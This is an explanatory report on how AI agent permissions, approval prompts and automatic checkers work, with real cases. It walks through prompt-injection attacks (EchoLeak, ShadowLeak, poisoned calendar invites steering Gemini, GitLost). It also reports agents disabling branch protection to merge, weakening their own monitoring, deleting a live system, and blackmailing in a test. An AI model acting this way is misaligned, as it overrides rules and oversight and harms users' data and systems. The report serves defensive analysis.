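When a cloud task needs a local file, Claude fetches a copy. Closing the app stops further fetching but doesn't delete the copies Claude has already made. Deleting the session removes them, subject to Anthropic's retention rules.

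### The operating system as another layer

For anything on the user's own computer, the operating system sets one more limit. If M stands for what it lets the app do, the calculation becomes:

E = G ∩ O ∩ S ∩ M

For local files, G is the set of folders the user has connected, since no outside provider is involved.

Since macOS 10.15, Mac apps have needed the user's consent to open files in places such as Desktop, Documents, Downloads and iCloud Drive, according to Apple. A broader permission, Full Disk Access, bypasses most of these separate controls. It can't override the Mac's ordinary file permissions, which determine which user accounts may open a file, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). The guide recommends Full Disk Access as usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble reaching a folder, but notes that this can leave many apps with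 access they don't need.

Apple announced on October 2, 2026 that it would tighten Full Disk Access on macOS. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces the company's post in full. Apple wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding." It expects the risks to "grow substantially" as AI agents become more capable and autonomous. In future, granting the permission will require "very explicit user action."

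The post is a warning from the company that controls the platform, and it gives no figures on how many apps misuse the permission. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, reported that it also omits when the new controls will arrive and how they will work. For now, Mac owners have to check for themselves which apps have Full Disk Access, in the Privacy & Security settings.

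Apple described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup apps work, which Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with that access on his own Mac were for backups. The others included app launchers, a newsreader and an American football game. He agreed that Apple's concerns about agents were well founded but feared that the changes would hamper ordinary utilities. Heer worried that Apple would disadvantage competing assistants by exempting its own, Siri. Both fears are about what Apple might do next, and neither is a reason to leave an agent with Full Disk Access that it doesn't need. Voorhees's list also shows how easily users can end up granting this access to many apps.

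Heer thinks Apple was responding to the journalist Jason Aten, who claimed that Meta's agent Muse had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. To reach them, Muse needed both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector in its own settings. Aten wrote that he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. Heer found the sequence of events confusing, and a developer who tried to reproduce it concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Whatever happened, Muse should be able to reach messages only when both settings allow it, so a mistake in the connector setting shouldn't have been enough to expose them with Full Disk Access off.

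Agents can also inherit this access from another program. According to The Eclectic Light Company, macOS traces a request back through the chain of programs behind it. A coding agent started from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, may therefore be able to open whatever Terminal can. Heer, for example, has given Terminal Full Disk Access to avoid repeated permission requests as he moves around his drives. The agent itself might not appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access, so a reviewer should also check which program starts it.

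### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's operations manager builds a workspace agent that handles mail. Dan, a colleague in sales, first tries it in ChatGPT, where he connects his own mailbox. His grant covers ten actions. The company has enabled eight of them, and the agent in ChatGPT supports six of those eight. Later, Dan uses the same agent in Slack, where it uses the manager's mailbox.

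| Mail action in the grant | Enabled by the company? | In ChatGPT, Dan's mailbox | In Slack, the manager's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search messages | Yes | Runs unasked | Runs unasked |
| Read a message | Yes | Runs unasked | Runs unasked |
| List folders | Yes | Runs unasked | Runs unasked |
| Look up contacts | Yes | Runs unasked | Runs unasked |
| Open an attachment | Yes | Not supported | Runs unasked |
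| Send a message | Yes | Asks first | Runs unasked |
| Move a message | Yes | Asks first | Asks first |
| Save a draft | Yes | Not supported | Not supported |
| Delete permanently | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forward all mail automatically | No | Blocked | Blocked |

In ChatGPT, Dan's effective permission covers six actions. The assistant can do four reads without asking, but must ask before either of the two writes. In Slack it covers seven actions, and sending needs no approval because the manager changed that setting. OpenAI's workspace agents ask before every write by default, but for some apps a builder can choose "Never ask". The manager might have chosen it because the agent kept stopping for approval on routine replies.

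The seven actions Dan has in Slack all apply to the manager's mailbox, which he couldn't access before, so they add to his original six and bring his total through the agent to thirteen. Comparing the two counts would show only one added action, opening attachments, and one fewer prompt. Ten of the thirteen actions run without a prompt. He can now search the manager's mail, open a contract that someone sent only to her, and send a message from her address without anyone approving it.

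The one remaining prompt in Slack does little for the manager either, because OpenAI describes the prompts in workspace agents as requests to the end user. If Dan asks the agent to move one of her messages, he approves the move.

No one had to break a rule for this to happen. The provider receives a valid token for the manager's mailbox, the company has enabled every action involved, and Slack requires a shared connection. Dan is using the manager's authority, much as the Tymshare user reached the billing file through the compiler. If the manager connected a service account that could open only the support team's mailbox, and turned the prompt for sending mail back on, the Slack column would still contain seven actions, but none of them would give access to her own mail.

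## How unclear permissions lead to leaks and unwanted actions

Dan could read the manager's mail through Slack even though nobody had attacked anything or broken a rule. Other failures start when an outsider sends a message or an agent does more than its user intended. The cases below differ in who held the authority, what crossed a boundary, and whether the fix was a change to permissions or to software.

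### An outsider's text steers an agent with private access

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads mail and files with the access of the employee who is using it. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let them exploit this access from outside by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee didn't have to click on anything and only had to ask Copilot a work question later. While gathering internal documents for its answer, Copilot also picked up the hostile email and followed the instructions hidden in it. Its answer included an image from an outside address, with private data written into the address. Her app loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the researchers.

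Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for outside links, and a browser rule that blocked unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three, the last by going through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but an image in its output could send data out, because loading an image contacts a server and the request can carry data. Someone who judged Copilot's effective permission from a list of its actions would have missed this, since the list would have shown many ways to read data and none to send it. A careful reviewer would therefore treat any assistant output that makes other software contact an outside system as a form of sending.

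Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public heard of it, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so both scores describe what could have happened. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that also began with an email but needed the victim to click a link. EchoLeak needed no click, so the victim had no chance to notice the attack before it worked.

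A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool ran in the cloud, so the data left from OpenAI's computers, and a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen no sign of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

Some assistants can also act on physical devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared files, and tested them on their own Google accounts using Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone, and Google Assistant. After someone asked an ordinary question about the week's events, the hidden instructions could make Gemini open a window in an apartment, switch on the boiler, start a Zoom video stream or send meeting titles to an outside server.

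The account's owner had connected the home devices so that Gemini could operate them on the owner's instructions. The invitation's sender could only add an event to the calendar, which some settings let anyone do. Google had tried to keep Gemini's parts separate by letting only a central coordinating model start the others. The hidden text reached that coordinator through the calendar results, and the coordinator itself then operated the window. Much the same error occurred with Hardy's compiler and the billing file.

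The surface mattered as well. Launching other apps, which the Zoom attack relied on, worked only on Android.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 harmful outcomes and rate ten of them as high risk or worse. That is 71%, although their abstract gives 73%. For one outcome, false information planted in Gemini's long-term memory, they rely on an earlier demonstration by someone else. They also say an attacker could use their results to build a self-spreading email attack.

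Their likelihood score averages six ratings from 0 to 3, covering equipment, skill, timing, prior knowledge, preparation and the victim's involvement. On the ratings in their text, a typical attack scores:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The label "very likely" starts at a score of 2.4. The score measures how easy an attack is to mount, not how often anyone tries one or how often an attempt succeeds.

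The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text, and tested these fixes itself. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would make the attacks "unlikely". They based this on rescoring the six ratings, to an average of 1.17 against a cut-off of 1.2, and did not repeat the attacks.

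### Permitted steps add up to something nobody approved

In EchoLeak, Copilot had permission to open the files and to contact Microsoft's own domains. Okta, which sells login and access-control software, points out that each action was authorised and that the harm came from combining them.

Combinations of permissions can also cause problems without an outside attacker. A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's branch protection blocked it. Branch protection is a set of rules that a change must satisfy before it joins the main code, such as a colleague's review. The agent turned the protection off, merged the change and turned the protection back on. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto found this in the agent's conversation log.

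The agent had the technical rights for all three steps. The developer had asked for the merge, but nobody had approved skipping the rules. Anyone who checked only the settings afterwards would have found the protection on, as before. An agent that merges code doesn't need the right to change the merge rules. Without that right, this agent would have had to stop and report the block.

In a demonstration called GitLost, the company Noma Security targeted a GitHub agent that could read across an organisation's code repositories and write public comments. Noma's researchers planted instructions in an issue, a kind of problem report, and the agent copied a private repository's contents into a public comment. O'Reilly connects the case to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Limiting the agent's reading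 to the repository where the issue appeared would have prevented the leak.

Calculating effective permission won't reveal such a chain by itself, because E and T list actions one at a time. An agent that can read three private sources and write to four outside destinations has seven entries on its list, but 3 × 4 = 12 ways to carry data out. Connecting a fourth source adds one entry and four more routes. Once T is complete, a reviewer can go through it again and mark every entry that reads private data, takes in outsiders' text or sends something out. An agent whose list includes all three kinds of entry deserves the closest review.

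It is hard to tell how common such agents are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* reports a finding by the security vendor Reco that 62% of agents combine running commands, file access and outbound network access. But Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 50% of a sample of 500 agent tools can run shell commands (commands typed to the operating system). Agents that can do all three things can't outnumber those that can run commands, so the two figures must use different samples or definitions. Reco also examined published tools, which may be able to do more than a given company allows.

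### One person's access, a whole channel's answer

Because a workspace agent in Slack needs a shared connection, it may use one person's access to answer a colleague's question, and the answer can reach people who didn't ask. Okta retells a scenario from South's paper in which a chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel under her own login. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens the budget and the executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to read, and posts an answer that shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

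The scenario is hypothetical. The closest documented case is GitLost, in which an agent read a private repository and then wrote for people who had no access to it.

Okta also presents four software flaws from 2025 as examples of the same pattern, but they match it only loosely. In Anthropic's Slack connector, an injected instruction could make an agent put private data in a link, and Slack's preview feature would then contact the attacker's server. Anthropic archived the connector instead of patching it. Another flaw, at ServiceNow, let an attacker impersonate anyone whose email address they knew. Checking who receives the answer would not have stopped this, because the attacker would have appeared to be the genuine user.

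Okta's remedy is to check every recipient's permissions before the agent fetches anything. If P₁ is what the first member of the channel may read, P₂ what the second may read, and so on, the agent may use only:

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The agent receives a token limited to that intersection. In the salary scenario, the agent would never open the schedules, because the analyst can't. A filter that checks a finished answer for sensitive material acts later and might miss a salary mentioned in passing.

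This protection makes the agent less useful, and the loss grows with the size of the channel. If each of ten members can read 90% of the company's files, and their access is unrelated, the agent can use only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the files. With 20 members, the share falls to 12%. Colleagues' access usually overlaps more than that, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but one contractor with very little access could still leave the agent with almost no files to use. Even the CFO, when asking in that channel, would get an answer limited to what the contractor is allowed to see.

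The check also depends on accurate permission records, and Okta acknowledges that out-of-date records produce wrong answers. A folder that someone once shared with the whole company by mistake would pass the check. So would an answer posted to a channel on Monday, even if someone who joins on Thursday can scroll back and read it. Okta says its software can do the calculation in milliseconds, but the company sells the permission engine, the token store and the service for cleaning up the records.

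A small company can get some of the benefit more cheaply. The operations manager could give her Slack agent an account with access only to what everyone in the channel may see, and answer anything else in private. Somebody would have to review the account's access whenever the channel's membership changed.

Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents staff build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials and bypass the usual security controls. The article draws on a vendor's report.

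### A vague instruction becomes permission

Like the dinner request, most work requests leave out the limits on what the agent may do. An experienced colleague would know what the company tolerates, or would ask, but an agent may treat anything its credential allows as part of the job.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why.

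An incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 shows the link between permission and harm more plainly. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated a live production system when it had a minor bug to fix. Starting over can be a reasonable way to repair a developer's test copy, but doing so on a live system interrupts the people who depend on it.

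Amazon publicly blamed misconfigured access controls and called the incident user error. SecurityBuzz's account is second-hand, so it does not reliably establish what the engineers asked for. The deletion is good evidence that the credential included permission to delete the whole system, which a minor fix should not have needed.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a staged demonstration in which an agent asked to close a ticket deleted a table from a production database. The agent's credential was valid. The login system checks who is connecting, and the database identifies a service account that could belong to a person, a script or a language model. Neither checks whether closing a ticket should involve deleting a table. The demonstration shows that ordinary controls can allow this, but not how often it happens.

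A better request would set limits as well as a goal. For example, the operations manager might write, "Correct the rounding error in the invoice report. Change only the report's code. If that isn't enough, stop and tell me." These instructions remove some of the guesswork, but the agent still has to follow them.

Zorz cites a deliberately artificial test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4, given a goal of its own, blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules cut the rate to 37%. Anthropic says it hasn't seen the behaviour in real use, and Opus 4 is an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But the test shows that a model can break rules even when they are clear. A credential that doesn't allow deletion protects the invoice database even if the agent ignores the manager's instructions.

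### Over-reach without an attacker

The branch-protection case comes from records that Pluto collected by monitoring its customers' AI use. In September and October 2026, Pluto recorded 74,037 findings that it rated as medium risk or higher in AI conversations. It classed 55% of them as tool misuse, meaning that an agent used its authorised tools in ways that "put data or systems at risk". Less than 1% involved prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal.

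These figures suggest that a company will encounter ordinary over-reach far more often than detected attacks, but they don't show that over-reach does more damage. One stolen mailbox could be worse than thousands of risky commands that caused no harm. Attackers also try to stay hidden. The EchoLeak email, for example, included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. A monitoring system will probably miss hijacked agents more often than agents that openly delete a folder.

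The definition of "put data or systems at risk" is also broad. It covers actions that did no harm, and Pluto uses automated ratings to decide what counts. The company reports that an agent ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it on 47% of machines, counting only the machines where it raised a critical alert. Programmers routinely use that command to clear out temporary files. Pluto treats these findings as pattern matches that it hasn't confirmed as attacks.

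In its data, 94% of organisations with heavy agent use (at least 1,000 sessions a month that report a permission setting) had at least one session with approval prompts switched off. With so many sessions, a very low rate is enough to produce a high percentage. If only three sessions in every thousand ran without prompts, and each was independent of the others, an organisation with 1,000 sessions would have about a 95% chance of at least one. Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, told Zorz that the 94% "isn't a share of users."

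Pluto rated 10.2% of sessions that wrote code as medium risk or higher, and 10.6% of those that built automations or agents, compared with 3.2% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents. Some of this gap is expected, because an agent writing code usually has more powerful tools than one drafting a letter. Still, a reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with agents that do the first two kinds of work. In the median organisation that Pluto monitors, 55% of the people using coding agents aren't developers, so these agents may be in use well outside the engineering department. Pluto hasn't published a comparison of how developers and non-developers behave.

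Pluto Security sells a platform for overseeing what employees build with AI, so it benefits when ordinary use looks risky. Its records also come from organisations that chose its monitoring, and these may differ from others. However, it had little commercial reason to play down prompt injection, which worries many buyers of security software.

Other sources also report that over-reach is widespread, but their evidence has similar weaknesses. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% figure counts an enterprise that saw a single stray action the same as one that sees them daily. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, which suggests that many organisations can't count these events reliably. Cyera's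 *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, which can show how agents go wrong but not how often.

Unused access may explain part of the problem. Cyera (2026), another security vendor, found that 96% of enterprise permissions go unused. An agent working through an employee's account may try permissions the employee has never used.

### Which failures better permissions would have prevented

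One way to sort these cases is to ask whether narrower permissions alone would have prevented the harm, with the software and model unchanged and the agent still able to do its job. If so, permissions were the problem, even if other things also went wrong.

| Case | Narrower permission that still allows the job | Would it have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Fewer files within Copilot's reach | No, but less data could have leaked |
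| Gemini and the window | No home controls while answering a calendar question | Yes |
| Branch protection | Merging without the right to change the rules | Yes |
| GitLost | Reading only the repository where the issue appeared | Yes |
| Salaries in Slack | An account limited to what the whole channel may read | Yes |
| Kiro | Editing code without the right to delete the live system | Yes |
| ServiceNow impersonation | None, since the attacker passed as a real user | No |

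EchoLeak was mainly a software failure. An assistant that summarises mail has to read mail, some of it from strangers, so Microsoft had to close the route through which the data leaked. Clearer permissions wouldn't have helped much, because it was already clear that Copilot could read whatever the employee could. The ServiceNow flaw was in how the system recognised users, which no agent setting could have fixed.

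In the Gemini and GitLost cases, the model also made an error by following a stranger's text. With narrower permissions, it could still have made that error, but the error would have had no effect. The same is true of Kiro if the model misjudged the situation when it deleted the system. OpenAI's monitoring incidents are harder to classify. Agents without permission to change the monitoring couldn't have weakened it that way, but OpenAI couldn't explain the behaviour, so nobody can be sure what they would have tried instead.

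The test gives a less clear answer for much of what Pluto recorded. A coding agent often has to delete folders to do its work, and the same command can clear temporary files or wipe out a month of someone's drafts. Removing the agent's permission to delete would stop both useful and harmful deletions, so the remaining question is when it should have to ask first.

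## Deciding when to ask the user

An agent can ask for permission when the user sets it up, when it first needs something, before every action, once for a whole plan, or only when an action looks risky. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how permission prompts work, not measurements.

| When the agent asks | What speaks for it | On a phone | With the user absent |
|---|---|---|---|
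| At setup | One interruption, before any work starts | A long list of permissions needs scrolling | Access continues with no further questions |
| At first use | The user can see why the agent wants access | The task behind the request may be on another screen | The task stops at the first new need |
| Before each action | The user sees the exact action | Repeated notifications invite quick taps | The task stops at almost every step |
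| Once for a plan | The user sees how the steps fit together | Approving everything is easier than reading to the last step | The agent may change course with nobody to approve it |
| Above a risk level | Few interruptions | A short notification may omit the risky detail | Risky actions wait, but wrongly sorted ones go ahead |

### At setup or at first use

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions during installation. The user was present and hadn't yet granted the app any access, so this should have been a good time to ask. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people paid attention to, understood and acted on these lists. Its abstract describes an online survey of 308 Android users and a separate laboratory study. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% didn't know that permissions existed,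 according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012).

Asking at first use at least connects the request to something the user is doing. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015), a field study, found that it matters whether the user can see why an app needs access. It argued that phones could show far fewer prompts by asking only about new combinations of app, resource and context. For apps running in the background, it suggested an indicator that shows when the app is using a resource, which doesn't interrupt the user but doesn't block the access either.

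A simple first-use prompt doesn't account for context. Suppose the dinner agent asks to read the calendar to find a free evening, and the user agrees. An hour later, it tries to read the calendar again to fill in a restaurant's booking form. The app and the resource are the same, so a system that records only those two won't ask again, although the user might well have refused.

Some newer designs for agents have a similar weakness. Two of the 21 proposed permission systems reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse those adjustments. One hurried answer could therefore affect many later tasks.

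### Before each action

A prompt before each action shows the user exactly what the agent is about to do while they can still stop it, but the number of prompts is a problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most of the actions that assistants ask to take are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

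Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes could explain a poor result overall, but the decline over the session looks more like fatigue.

People who use these tools at work describe something similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest.

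Even a careful reader may not learn much from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports having both problems. One prompt was for running a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. A better prompt would show the command and describe its effect, for example "this will delete 40 files in Invoices".

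### Once for a whole plan

A plan lets the user judge steps together and possibly notice when steps that are each permitted would together leak information. People also seem to take plans more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but users must still have read the plans to judge them.

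Google's Gemini Agent uses this approach. It lists its tasks, and the user can confirm or decline each one, or press "Confirm all" or "Decline all". "Confirm all" saves time when every item is obvious, but it also lets users approve items they haven't read. The agent should also ask before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases.

The other weakness is that agents change course. If the restaurant in the approved plan is full, the agent has to choose another, and the user's approval may not cover the new one's deposit. Checking with the user during the task can help. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. The researchers placed checkpoints where a model predicted they would save the most time, accounting for both the interruptions and the work users would otherwise have to redo.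 Compared with a single check at the end, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

The checkpoint that saves the most time may not prevent harm. It might come just after the agent has sent an email, when the user can correct the next step but can't take the message back.

### Only above a risk level

To ask only about risky actions, someone must first sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then approves known low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. With a few broad categories, it will block or ask about many safe actions, but a long list of narrow categories is hard to maintain.

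At the third of ChatGPT's four levels, "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT decides which actions count as low-risk. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message, editing a file, changing who can see something and buying something. Most of what an office assistant does beyond reading could fit that description, so the number of prompts depends heavily on how ChatGPT applies it. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer the loosest level, "Allow all actions", although it may be available for a single app or account.

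The approval card can also change the permission level. Besides "Allow once", it may offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow", which also apply to future actions. A user who only wants to dismiss a notification can therefore grant lasting permission. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review.

Gemini Spark is also "designed to ask" before higher-stakes actions, which include sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. On the same page, Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes and that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. It also advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. "Designed to ask" describes an intention,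 so someone setting up Spark shouldn't treat the confirmation as a guarantee, especially for work that runs overnight.

### How many harmful actions a user catches

Suppose an assistant takes 200 actions a day, of which 6 are harmful. These numbers are invented. If every action produces a prompt and the user reads 1 in 10, she catches 0.6 harmful actions a day on average:

6 × 0.1 = 0.6

Now suppose only 20 actions produce a prompt, 5 harmful ones among them, and she reads half of the prompts:

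5 × 0.5 = 2.5

She reads 10 prompts instead of 20 and catches about four times as many harmful actions. The sixth harmful action runs without a prompt. Everything depends on how well the software picks the 20:

| Harmful actions among the 20 prompts | Caught on average | Harmful actions that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 (the average if software picks at random) | 0.3 | 5.4 |

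The break-even point is 1.2 harmful actions among the 20 that trigger prompts. Below that, she would be better off with a prompt for every action, even though she would ignore most of the prompts.

A user may also approve a harmful request after reading it, although the example assumes otherwise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For one group, a model chose ten actions that needed a prompt, including all seven that overreached. Participants in this group still approved 46% of those seven.

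Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few would mind. But in the same group, 43% let it read private messages and 36% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

A second group in the study got a prompt for each of the 18 actions and blocked slightly more of the overreach, about 60% compared with 54%. With so few actions, sorting them did not make people safer. The argument for fewer prompts applies to people who face dozens or hundreds of them, and someone whose assistant acts five times a day can probably review every request.

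Yan's third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. It's unclear why they approved so much more, and Yan had recruited some of them separately, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Still, the result suggests that people who write their own rules won't necessarily be stricter.

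### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answer. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, by Wijesekera and colleagues (2017), proposed that phones use such predictions to decide permissions automatically, and ask the user only when the system couldn't determine what was appropriate.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could predict which data people would let an AI agent share. The researchers asked 205 people in the US which data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. They then combined a language model, which had each person's earlier answers, with a second method that used the answers of similar people. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It was right 94.4% of the time where it was most confident, but this covered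 only about 26% of the requests, so the user would have to answer the other three-quarters.

Accuracy makes the system look better than it is. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test data, 5,244 were permissions to share, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system was right slightly less often, at 66.9%. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. The test also left out "ask me next time" answers, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

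A more basic problem with predicting users' choices is that those choices can be mistakes. At least once, 97% of participants shared data that a task didn't need. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would repeat these mistakes faster and without anyone checking. Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that software shouldn't treat a run of approvals for a coding agent as a settled preference, because the user may be tired.

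### Automatic approval by a second model

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code asks a different question. Instead of predicting whether the user would click "yes", a second model checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For most other actions, the process Anthropic describes runs as follows:

1. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither a persuasive agent nor a hostile page can easily sway it.
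2. It gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If there is no screen on which to ask, it ends the session.

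The last step is a sensible answer to the problem of the absent user, since the work stops when nobody can respond.

In Anthropic's first tests, the complete system missed 17% of real actions in which Claude had gone too far and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Without the second look, the quick check would have missed only 6.6% of the actions that went too far, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones.

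The 0.4% rate is more reliable than the 17% rate because it comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own employees, while the 17% comes from only 52 cases, of which about nine were misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but took the user's words to permit more than they clearly did. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history.

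Anthropic later reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands it had planted for the 1,053 testers. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An independent test gives a much less favourable picture. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave routine maintenance tasks to Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded what each product's checker did with actions outside the task's limits, and with permitted ones:

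| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

A checker with Anthropic's miss rate of 17% would stop about five of the six harmful actions in the invented example, while one with a miss rate of 54% would stop fewer than three.

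The two sets of results differ mostly because the tests used different kinds of action. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were plainly dangerous. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed removing only the user's own. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tools' output stated the limit that the action broke, so a careful person in the checker's place would also have had to guess.

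When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. Giving the Codex and Qwen checkers a stronger model had brought no such improvement. The agents also behaved better, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so ordinary users would probably write less precise ones. The results are still good evidence for telling an agent which files it may change and whose.

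Users also need to know when a model is answering permission requests for them. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking. The only way they found to turn this off was to remove the tool's access. Codex had a clear switch for its automatic reviewer, which was off by default. Both products may have changed since, so the setting is worth testing with a harmless action.

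### The dispute over friction

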